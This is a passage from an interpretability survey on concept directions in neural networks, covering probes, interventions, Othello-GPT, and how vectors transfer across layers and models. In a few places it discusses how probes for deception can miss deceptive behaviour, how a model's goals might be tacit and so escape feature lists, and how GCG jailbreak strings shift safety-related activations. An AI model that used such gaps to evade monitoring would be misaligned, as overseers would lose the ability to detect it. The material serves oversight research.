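The two explanations can both be true, since Braun compares whole datasets and Gao and colleagues compare single inputs. Under the second explanation, the concepts still add together as directions but overlap too much for anyone to move one alone, so a failed attempt at steering isn't evidence that the concept has no direction.

### What an intervention adds to a probe

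A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the direction at all. A successful intervention rules that possibility out. Interventions can also reveal large differences that probes miss. In the 13B model, two truth directions classified equally well, but intervening on them had effects of 0.33 and 0.85. A vector that steers a model may be enough for someone who only wants to control it.

That a network ordinarily uses a feature is a stronger claim. The best evidence for it comes from swaps that keep activations close to those real inputs produce and change the output in a specific way predicted beforehand. The prediction should also hold on new kinds of input, and the same change along other plausible directions should have a smaller effect. The truth direction passes the test on new topics, but the effect of the direction for likely text is uncomfortably close to that of the truth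 direction. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even if a network and an algorithm agree under every matching intervention, this may not reveal where in the network each variable is.

Removing a direction tests whether the network needs it, but the result is easy to interpret only if performance drops. If performance stays the same, the network may still use the direction, because a second copy of the signal can make up for the erased one.

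## Is a concept direction one of the network's own features?

A network can depend on a direction that researchers have mislabeled. The best-documented case is a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. Probes found the state of the board in its activations, and editing that state changed its moves, but the labels researchers first tried were slightly wrong.

### Black and white, mine and yours

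In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3 followed by D3, and the network had to predict the next square. Nobody gave it the rules or told it there was a board. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a version trained without the games that open on C4, one of the four possible first moves, did almost as well (0.02%).

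Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe with a hidden layer got about 98% of squares right at the network layer where it did best, but linear probes did poorly, so they concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes were 62% to 75% accurate, depending on the layer. They then replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. A linear probe for these labels got 91% of squares right at the earliest point they tested and over 99% in the later layers.

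A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's. Suppose the network stores +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Over a whole game, black and white discs then both average about zero, so a linear probe can't separate them. About 47% of squares are empty. A probe that recognised all the empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest would get 47% plus half of 53%, or about 74%, which is close to the linear probes' best score. The nonlinear probe could do better by combining "mine" with whose turn it was. Nanda's post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* explains this encoding by the network's need to predict moves for both players. With "mine" and "yours", a single rule for legal moves covers both.

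To test whether the network uses these directions, Nanda and colleagues chose a new state for one square in each of 1,000 positions and added the vector for that state to the residual stream at every layer. They then took as many of the network's most likely moves as there were legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Adding the vectors reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10.

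However, Li and colleagues had already edited the board using their probe for black and white, with an average of 0.12 errors. Their edits worked even though the labels were off, because in any single position, turning a black disc white is the same as turning "mine" into "yours" or the reverse. The experiment therefore can't distinguish between the two sets of labels. The evidence for "mine" is that one fixed vector works on both players' turns, whereas a vector for "black" would have to reverse after every move.

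The network also had an unexpected direction for discs that had just been flipped, which researchers would have missed if they had looked only for the colour of each disc. Subtracting this direction from the activations for a flipped disc reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so it affects the moves too.

### Reading directions and storing directions

Even with the right label, a probe's vector may not be the direction in which the network stores the concept, as the truth directions in Llama 2 suggested. Suppose a layer has two numbers. Let $s$ be how strongly a text is French and $n$ an unrelated property, such as how formal it is, and let the activation be

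$$x=(s+3n,\ n)$$

Each unit of French adds (1, 0), so the network stores French along (1, 0). Each unit of formality adds (3, 1). To read French accurately, a probe has to cancel the formality, which it can do with the vector (1, −3):

$$x\cdot(1,-3)=(s+3n)-3n=s$$

A French text with $n=2$ is at (7, 2) and scores 1 along the reading direction (1, −3). A non-French text with $n=3$ is at (9, 3) and scores 0, although its first number is larger. The cosine similarity between the reading direction and the storing direction (1, 0) is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32, which is an angle of about 72 degrees.

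Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) described this problem in brain research in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In one of their examples, two conditions differ only in the first of two measurement channels. The best classifier gives the second channel twice as much weight as the first, because it uses the second to cancel noise in the first. A surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function could therefore operate in the wrong place.

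*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) points out that a probe's direction can depend almost entirely on what the probe has to cancel. Suppose the network stored French along (0, 1) instead, so that the activation was $(3n,\ s+n)$. The probe would still have to be at right angles to (3, 1), so it would lie on the same line as (1, −3). Moving French by 90 degrees would change only the probe's sign and length. A probe in a real layer has thousands of dimensions available, but it still has to cancel everything else that varies.

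The difference between reading and storing directions matters when researchers use a probe's vector for something other than reading. Adding the probe's vector, (1, −3), to an activation lowers formality by 3 and raises French by 10, while adding the storing direction, (1, 0), raises French by 1 and changes nothing else. TCAV, which tests whether a concept affects a prediction, also uses a classifier's vector. Suppose the network's score for some class is $n$, so French has no effect on it. A small step along (1, −3) still lowers the score, so TCAV's result would be that French counts against the class. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) notes that many studies of image networks use reading directions where storing directions would fit better. Some tasks need both, such as removing French from (7, 2). We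 can use the reading direction to measure how much French there is, which is 1, and then subtract that amount of the storing direction, which leaves (6, 2).

Haufe and colleagues also show how to convert a reading direction $w$ into a storing direction $a$:

$$a=\frac{\Sigma_x\,w}{\mathrm{Var}(w\cdot x)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma_x$ records how much each coordinate of the activations varies and how the coordinates vary together. If $s$ and $n$ are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1,

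$$\Sigma_x=\begin{pmatrix}10&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying this by (1, −3) gives (1, 0), as it should. The study *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* used the formula to find which brain areas contributed to its speech decoder. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) makes the same criticism of concept vectors in neural networks, where ordinary classifiers don't separate the concept from everything else that varies. As in the truth example, a difference-in-means vector avoids this particular problem, provided that French and other texts are equally formal on average.

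### Almost at right angles

The two directions can be much further apart without any loss of accuracy. In their paper on how many features a layer can hold, Garg and colleagues prove, as Proposition 9, that every feature's reading direction can be almost at right angles to its storing direction. Their construction adds one shared vector to all the storing directions and a different shared vector to all the reading directions. With two features in four dimensions, it could look like this:

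| | Storing direction | Reading direction |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 3) |
| Feature 2 | (0, 1, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 3) |

Each reading direction has a dot product of 1 with its own feature's storing direction and 0 with the other's, so both features can be read perfectly. But feature 1's reading and storing directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.1. The two features' storing directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, so someone comparing them might conclude that the features were nearly the same. Each feature's reading direction has to be nearly at right angles to the other features' storing directions, but no other pairs of directions have to be.

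Garg and colleagues show that such arrangements are possible, but not that training produces them. They also need long vectors, because if all the vectors have length 1 and the readings are exact, each feature's two directions must be identical. The vectors in the table are about 3.2 long.

The result is also relevant to whether an SAE latent's encoder vector or its decoder vector is the feature's true direction. Garg and colleagues argue that a feature can be stored along one direction and read along another, so there may be no single true direction.

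### Mixed concepts and chosen opposites

Difference-in-means vectors pick up any concept that tends to occur with the intended one. Suppose French adds (2, 0) to the activation and being a recipe adds (0, 2). If 80% of the French texts and 20% of the others are recipes, the average activations are (2, 1.6) for French texts and (0, 0.4) for the others, and their difference is (2, 1.2). Adding this vector would make a text French and also push it 60% of the way towards being a recipe. With a threshold halfway between the two averages, the vector still classifies French and other texts correctly whether or not they are recipes, so its accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

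A trained probe would do better here because, given enough examples of all four combinations, it would learn that only the first number matters. Haufe and colleagues' conversion wouldn't help, because it would turn the correct probe back into (2, 1.2). Neither a probe nor a difference in means is always safer, since unrelated variation can turn a probe away from the direction that stores the concept, and correlated concepts can do the same to a difference in means. If every French text were a recipe and no other text was, nothing in the data would distinguish the two concepts.

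*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) tries to separate correlated concepts after researchers have computed their vectors. Using an SAE, which needs no labels, doesn't solve the problem either, because the SAE can absorb a general feature into the latent for a more specific one.

The choice of opposite, which affected the vector for calm, can also change a concept vector's direction by a large angle. Suppose the average activations are (3, 1) for French texts, (2, −1) for German and (0, 3) for Spanish. An equal mixture of German and Spanish averages (1, 1), and subtracting that from the French average gives (2, 0). Subtracting the German average alone gives (1, 2), and subtracting the Spanish average alone gives (3, −2). These last two vectors are about 97 degrees apart, although each is a reasonable way to represent what makes a text French.

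A network that has to distinguish French from the other two languages might use several of these contrasts, or it might use the position (3, 1) itself, which doesn't depend on any comparison. If a concept occupies a circle, as the days of the week appear to, a single vector can't capture all of it.

### Vectors that change in different ways

Probe weights and steering vectors are both lists of numbers of the same length, so researchers often compare them by cosine similarity or use one in place of the other. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that the two are different kinds of object because they transform differently under a change of coordinates.

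The difference is like that between a shopping list and a price list. Suppose someone buys 2 kilograms of apples at 2 euros per kilogram and 1 litre of milk at 1 euro per litre. The quantities are (2, 1), the prices are also (2, 1), and the bill is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 euros. If we measure the apples in grams instead, the quantities become (2000, 1) and the prices (0.002, 1). The bill is still 5 euros, but the cosine similarity between the two lists falls from 1 to 0.0025 because it depends on the units.

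A steering vector is like the quantities, since it is an amount that researchers add to the activation. Probe weights are like the prices, since they determine how much each unit counts towards the score. If a matrix $A$ changes the coordinates of the activations, the steering vector $v$ and the probe $w$ become

$$v'=Av,\qquad w'=A^{-\top}w$$

The score $w\cdot v$ doesn't change, just as the bill doesn't, but the angle between the two vectors can.

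This matters mainly because a network's design lets some of its coordinates change without affecting its outputs. One example was the final activations and the unembeddings. Another is an attention head's queries and keys, the vectors whose dot products it uses to compare tokens. In the basic design, we could multiply all the queries by any invertible $A$ and all the keys by $A^{-\top}$, which could change the angles between the keys but not the network's outputs.

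This change has no effect on the residual stream, where most concept vectors come from. If we allow only rotations and uniform scaling, probe and steering directions turn together, so comparing them by cosine similarity makes sense. Yao and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which changes of coordinates their claims should hold under, rather than rejecting such comparisons. Using probe weights as a steering vector requires more, because the vector's length then matters as well as its direction.

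Researchers also need to be explicit within a single study. According to Yao and colleagues, Arditi and others used one difference-in-means vector in two ways to study why chat models refuse requests. They added the vector to the activations in one experiment, where its length mattered, and removed the activations' component along its direction in another, where its length didn't. Both interventions worked, but Yao and colleagues think the conclusion that a single direction controls refusal is stronger than either experiment supports by itself.

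One objection is that a researcher studies one trained network, and the angles in it are facts about that network even if other weights would have worked equally well. Yao and colleagues accept this, but say that the claim is then about that set of weights, and that a more general claim requires showing that the angles are stable across training runs.

### When there may be no feature to find

Looking for a feature's correct label and vector assumes that the feature exists. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith argues that some of a network's knowledge may not correspond to any feature.

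Smith first questions whether the world divides neatly into simple concepts. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a combination of breeds, and it isn't obvious whether a network should have one direction for dogs and another for greyhounds. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes by combining one of three colours with one of three shapes. Six directions describe this fully. A large enough SAE might learn nine, one for each combination, and all nine would be easy to name. The longer list would look more complete but hide how the network combines colours with shapes.

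A name also leaves much unexplained. If a network has a direction for Arabic, it might detect the Arabic alphabet or respond to grammar, and a response to grammar would be much harder to explain. A name also may not hold in every context. Smith studied latents that helped small language models track whether a noun was singular or plural. In ordinary text, many of the same latents were most active on something more specific. Smith therefore thinks researchers should work out what a representation means from what the network does with it.

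The most far-reaching objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A chess player could look up a stored rule for how knights move, but something then has to apply the rule. If that always took another stored rule, the process would never end. At some point the system must behave correctly without consulting a rule, and it then represents the rule only tacitly. Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero might rank one move above another because the move did better in a search through many possible continuations. The ranking has to be represented somewhere in the system, but the reasons for it may not be stored explicitly.

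If a language model's goals were tacit in this way, researchers could examine all of its features without finding the goals. This would undermine enumerative safety, the proposal to list all of a model's features and check whether any are dangerous.

The argument shows only that this could happen. AlphaZero's search is a separate procedure that uses a neural network, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find such a search inside a language model. One reader of the essay replied that current methods can't distinguish a network that lacks the right kind of features from one whose features people can't understand. Smith disagreed in principle, because a structure that clearly does a job but doesn't fit a description in terms of directions would count against the hypothesis. But Smith accepted that the hypothesis is hard to test on its own.

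Othello-GPT is a small example of how a correct set of features can leave behaviour unexplained. From about the middle of the game, the network had often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it uses simpler shortcuts when few squares are left. Editing its representation of the board late in the game still changed its moves as expected, so it seems to use the board as well. A complete list of "mine", "yours" and "empty" directions would not reveal the shortcuts.

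### What counts as a feature

Some disagreements about whether researchers have found a feature come from different definitions of "feature". The table applies five of these definitions to the concept "this disc is black" in Othello-GPT.

| Definition of a feature | Used by | Is "black" a feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Any concept or relation in the input that researchers try to measure or manipulate | Lee and colleagues | Yes |
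| Any function that assigns a number to each text, whatever network reads it | Garg and colleagues | Yes, even if the network doesn't store it |
| A property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron | Elhage and colleagues | Unknown without larger networks |
| A structure in activation space that predicts a concept and affects the output | Barez and colleagues | Arguably, since edits based on it worked |
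| A direction with a specific function in the network | Smith, in stating the strong hypothesis | No, but "mine" is |

The first two definitions let researchers ask whether a network stores a given feature, while the last one describes an answer. Studies cause confusion when they switch between definitions, for example by choosing "black" as the feature to look for and then reporting that the network has a feature for black. Smith avoids this by calling a direction in the network an "atom" and using "feature" only for what the direction might represent. Doumanoglou and colleagues instead call a pair of directions "interpretable" if it relates to a concept that makes sense to people, and "influential" if it relates to a concept that the network consistently uses to make predictions. A pair can be either one without the other.

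Even if we define features by what the network uses, we can sometimes describe the same activation in more than one way. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects, with a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between them. The neuron could be a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. People usually think in terms of distance, but Newton's formula divides by its square. If the later layers also divide by squared distance, then squared distance is a better description of the network's variable, just as "mine" was a better description than "black".

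### Using a vector anyway

Someone who only wants to detect or change something in a network may not need to know whether a concept direction is one of the network's own features. Haufe and colleagues point out that a surgeon has to know where a brain function is located, but someone designing a device that lets paralysed patients communicate through their brain activity mainly needs accurate readings. Similarly, a probe that reliably flags harmful requests is useful whatever its vector represents. The unstable vectors computed from eight stories per side would be poor evidence about how a model represents compassion, but many of them could still sort stories well.

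The drawback is that a vector which works for unknown reasons can stop working for unknown reasons. The French probe (1, −3) works because formality always adds (3, 1) to the activation. Suppose that in legal documents it adds (1, 1) instead. The probe's score is then

$$(s+n)-3n=s-2n$$

so a French contract with $s=1$ and $n=1$ scores −1, even though the network stores French exactly as before. Tests on ordinary texts wouldn't have revealed this. A researcher who knew what the probe was cancelling would at least have known what to check.

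This also matters more for ruling out cases than for finding them. When researchers use a vector for deception to find possible examples, they can check each one by other means, as with leads from SAEs. But if they find none, the model may still be deceptive, because its deceptive behaviour could depend on a related variable that people haven't thought to label or, if Smith is right about tacit representation, on no single variable.

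## Does a concept keep its place across data, layers and models?

The French probe that failed on legal documents found a place for the concept that held only for the texts it was trained on. Calling a concept's place specific suggests that it should stay the same when the text changes, and perhaps also across layers or across trained networks. These are separate claims. In each case, a vector may keep its exact numbers, only its effect on the output, or only its angles to the vectors for other concepts.

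### One direction, several meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages prepared for question answering, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They took the final activation at a special token that stands for the whole sentence, chose one of its 768 entries, and read the ten sentences from each collection with the highest values for that entry.

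On Quora, entry 221 was highest for questions about the meaning of song lyrics. In the question-answering passages, it was highest for sentences that began with dates, and in the novels, for sentences about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who looked at only one collection would have formed a convincing but wrong account of the entry.

The patterns held up when two people judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-scoring or random. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for single entries, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. But a typical entry had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

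A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose Quora questions lie around (0, 5) and sentences from novels around (0, −5), and we rank them by their first coordinate. The top Quora questions are near (2, 5) and the top sentences from novels are near (2, −5). Each group looks coherent because BERT places similar sentences close together, but the groups are 10 units apart and need not have anything in common. A linear classifier could tell the four collections apart with high accuracy, which is consistent with this explanation.

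Some directions did keep a meaning across collections. For each entry and each of 915 common words, the researchers sorted the sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of the entry-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four collections, though chance would produce almost none. The words were mostly very common, such as "can" and "is".

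Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore distinguish between global and dataset-level concepts. A global concept becomes more common along a direction from any starting point, while a dataset-level concept does so only within the part of the space that one kind of text occupies. The researchers also describe local concepts, which have no direction but form clusters, and so can still occupy a specific region.

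The paper calls the 768 entries neurons, and Shone and Dunlap list it among the findings that turned researchers away from neurons. But the entries are axes of the residual stream, not units of an MLP block, so it isn't surprising that random directions did equally well. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote one particular next word may avoid the illusion, because their effect is the same in any context. Its top-scoring prompts for each neuron came from at least two kinds of text, but it acknowledges that a neuron could still be most active in only one kind.

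testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the same concern about the recent claims by Cammarata and by Tigges and colleagues that most neurons have one main job. The post asks for tests on gibberish, on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself, on system prompts (a developer's standing instructions), and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It offers no data, but these are the texts on which a model is most likely to behave unexpectedly, and a description that holds only for ordinary web pages would be of little help there.

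### Concept vectors on new text

Researchers usually compute a concept vector from both positive and negative examples, so it is more likely to carry over to new data than a label based on ten top-scoring sentences. Scherbakov and colleagues computed 1,036 vectors from stories, and these still classified stories almost perfectly when the language, genre or writer was new. The researchers also presented the same stories to Qwen3-8B in five formats, including plain text, a user's message and the model's own reply. The vectors from different formats pointed in nearly the same direction, with average cosine similarities of roughly 0.92 to 0.97.

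They also tried the vectors on one of the kinds of text that testingthewaters lists, the strings produced by GCG attacks, in which a program searches for tokens that make a model comply with a harmful request. These attacks shifted the models' activations along safety-related directions, and steering against the shift reduced harmful answers without making the models refuse more harmless requests. The vectors were therefore still useful on text very unlike the stories.

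Other vectors carry over badly, such as the truth probe that failed on statements containing "not". Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, describe a similar problem with images. If every striped object in the examples is on the left, the vector may stand for "stripes on the left" and respond less to stripes on the right. They showed this using artificial images in which they controlled the colour, shape, texture and position of every object. They also suggest making such vectors on purpose, to test whether a network's use of a concept depends on its position in the image.

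### From one layer to the next

Nicolson and colleagues also ask whether concept vectors from two layers of one network can be equivalent. The vectors don't need to contain the same numbers, but adding either one must have the same effect on everything that follows. If $f$ is the computation that turns activations $a_1$ at the earlier layer into activations $a_2$ at the later one, the vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ are consistent if, for every input,

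$$f(a_1+v_1)=a_2+v_2$$

The condition is hard to meet because one fixed $v_2$ has to match the effect of $v_1$ for every activation. Suppose $f$ just applies ReLU and $v_1$ is (2, 0). Adding $v_1$ to (3, 1) changes the output by (2, 0). Adding it to (−1, 1) changes the output by only (1, 0), from (0, 1) to (1, 1). Adding it to (−3, 1) doesn't change the output at all, so no single $v_2$ fits all three cases.

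Nicolson and colleagues conclude that concept vectors can't be consistent across layers. TCAV can therefore give different results at different layers, so they recommend running it on several. But their condition for consistency is strict, and a concept that fails it can still be readable at every layer and have a broadly similar effect at each.

There is more reason to expect stability in the residual stream of a transformer, because each block adds to the stream instead of replacing it. If $g$ stands for what the blocks between two layers add, then

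$$f(a+v)=a+v+g(a+v)$$

The vector $v$ passes through unchanged, and only its effect on the blocks varies. The layers also share one set of axes, since a rotation that leaves the model's output unchanged has to rotate the stream at every layer. Not every part of the model shares these axes. Yao and colleagues point out that two vectors of equal length from different kinds of location, such as the stream and an attention head's keys, can't be compared without an explicit map between them.

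Shone and Dunlap tested this stability by moving neurons' outputs to layers other than their own. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If each layer used its own coordinates, a vector that adds "John" at layer 28 should add something else, or nothing recognisable, at a much earlier layer. They concluded that neurons write in an approximately fixed set of coordinates.

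This kind of stability is stronger than Nicolson and colleagues' idea in one way, because the vector's numbers stay the same, and weaker in another, because its effect only has to be roughly the same. The two findings don't conflict. The coordinates probably don't stay fixed all the way to the end of the network, since multiplying a middle-layer vector by the unembeddings often gives nonsense.

An input's nearest neighbours can change between layers even if the directions for each concept stay fixed, because the amounts along those directions can change. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations* (2025) found that nearest neighbours in activation space tend to differ between depths of the same model. Suppose the first coordinate records language and the second records topic. At an early layer, a French recipe is at (2, 0.5), a French contract at (2, 0) and an English recipe at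 (0, 0.5), so the French recipe is closest to the contract. If a later layer adds 3 to the second coordinate for recipes, the French recipe moves to (2, 3.5) and the English one to (0, 3.5), so the French recipe is now closest to the English recipe.

### Why two models' coordinates don't match

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations* also found that different models tend to have similar neighbours at corresponding depths. Nothing in training ties the first axis of one model's residual stream to the first axis of a separately trained model's, which is a problem for any direct comparison of their vectors. Comparing neighbours avoids this problem.

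Suppose model B is a copy of model A with the whole residual stream rotated by 90 degrees. The vectors for French and German are (2, 0) and (1, 1) in model A, and (0, 2) and (−1, 1) in model B. The two French vectors have a cosine similarity of 0, although the models behave identically. But the cosine similarity between French and German is 0.71 in both models. Researchers can therefore compare models by the angles between concepts within each one, even when the models have different numbers of dimensions.

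Real models seem to differ in much this way. McCann (2026) found that separately trained transformers used coordinates that differed by essentially a random rotation. An SAE trained on one model reconstructed another's activations worse than always guessing the average activation would. After McCann used a single batch of activations to fit one rotation for each pair of models, SAE dictionaries and steering vectors transferred between them without retraining.

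A fine-tuned model is an exception because it starts from another model's weights, so its neurons can be compared with the originals one by one. Shone and Dunlap made this comparison for models that had gained hidden or harmful behaviours through fine-tuning, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had.

Scherbakov and colleagues report that their concept vectors share a geometry across models from three families, meaning that the relations between concepts, not the vectors' coordinates, are stable. Some of the agreement may come from the stories used to compute the vectors. All the models read the same stories, and even an untrained network could give similar vectors to concepts whose stories use similar words. Using different stories for each model would be a harder test.

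### Joining two models together

A shared geometry would be more convincing if one model could use another's activations. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, ran the first layers of one model, converted the activation with a matrix $P$ and a constant $b$, and ran the remaining layers of another:

$$h_B\approx h_A P+b$$

They trained the maps to match the second model's activations and to undo each other when applied in both directions, but not to improve the output. So if the joined model predicts text well, it can't be because the map learned to predict text. The table gives the loss on web text. Lower is better, and guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8.

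| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller, then larger | Larger, then smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues take these scores as support for a weak form of universality, in which models trained on the same data share some features. The joined models clearly pass on a lot of information, but in every row they do worse than the smaller model alone, so the conversion loses much of the information each model needs.

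Individual directions transferred between models with mixed results. A probe trained on the smaller Pythia model was about as accurate on converted activations from the larger one as a probe trained directly on the larger model. Steering vectors that change the language of a reply transferred from one Gemma model to the other almost perfectly for some languages and hardly at all for others. Transferred SAEs worked better than random ones but much worse than SAEs trained on the larger model. Training a new SAE to high accuracy took 30% to 50% less computing when it started from a transferred one.

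These maps can stretch and skew the space, so they don't show that the angles between concepts match. Aligning the spaces with only a rotation and uniform scaling would be stronger evidence of a shared geometry, because those operations preserve every angle.

### Do models converge on one geometry?

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis that neural networks converge towards a shared representation of reality. *Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, could use one another's representations of facts.

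Suppose the recipient model reads "The capital of Germany is", which it would complete with "Berlin". The researchers take the donor model's activation at the word "France", convert it, and put it in place of the recipient's activation at "Germany". The swap succeeds if the recipient answers "Paris". The conversion is

$$\hat z_B=\mu_B+sR\,(z_A-\mu_A)$$

where $z_A$ is the donor's activation, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two models' average activations, $R$ is a rotation (reflections count too) and $s$ is a single number that adjusts the scale. For example, if $z_A$ is (3, 1), $\mu_A$ is (1, 1), $R$ turns vectors by 90 degrees, $s$ is 0.5 and $\mu_B$ is (5, 5), the offset (2, 0) becomes (0, 1) and the result is (5, 6).

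The researchers calculated the rotation from fewer than 5,000 facts that both models got right, and tested it on facts about other subjects. Over 20 pairs of models, the median success rate with the donor's activation was 41%, about three quarters of the 55% achieved with the recipient's own activation for "France". Controls such as random rotations never exceeded 2.2%.

Two further results suggest that the models share a common geometry, rather than each pair matching by a separate coincidence. Mapping one model to another through a third kept 99% of the direct rotation's accuracy in the median case, and a rotation that used only 256 dimensions of each model kept 74%. More flexible maps rarely did better. This is expected if the models differ mainly by a rotation, but it could also be because a flexible map has far more parameters to estimate from the same few thousand facts.

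This is the best evidence that separately trained models put facts about the same subjects in equivalent positions, up to a rotation. It doesn't extend to every concept. Some of Chen and colleagues' language vectors failed to transfer even between models in the same family, using a map more flexible than a rotation. Individual neurons match less well. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared activations over 100 million tokens in five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights, and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons had counterparts across them. Models can evidently arrange information similarly in the residual stream while computing it with different neurons. SAEs are a poor way to settle whether a concept keeps its place across models, because two SAEs can give different results even when trained on the same model.

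Convergence is also a stronger claim than similarity, because it implies that models become more alike as they improve. Cheng and colleagues' results show no obvious trend like this. Transferring activations into Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 35% of the time from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, 41% from the 9-billion-parameter version and 45% from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. However, the experiment wasn't designed to measure the effect of size, and using only facts that both models know may hide an effect of size.

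Much of the agreement could also come from similar training data rather than convergence on reality. Language models learn from overlapping web text, and how often a subject and its answer appear together predicts whether a model represents the relation between them linearly. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare models trained on texts that describe the same world but share as little wording as possible.
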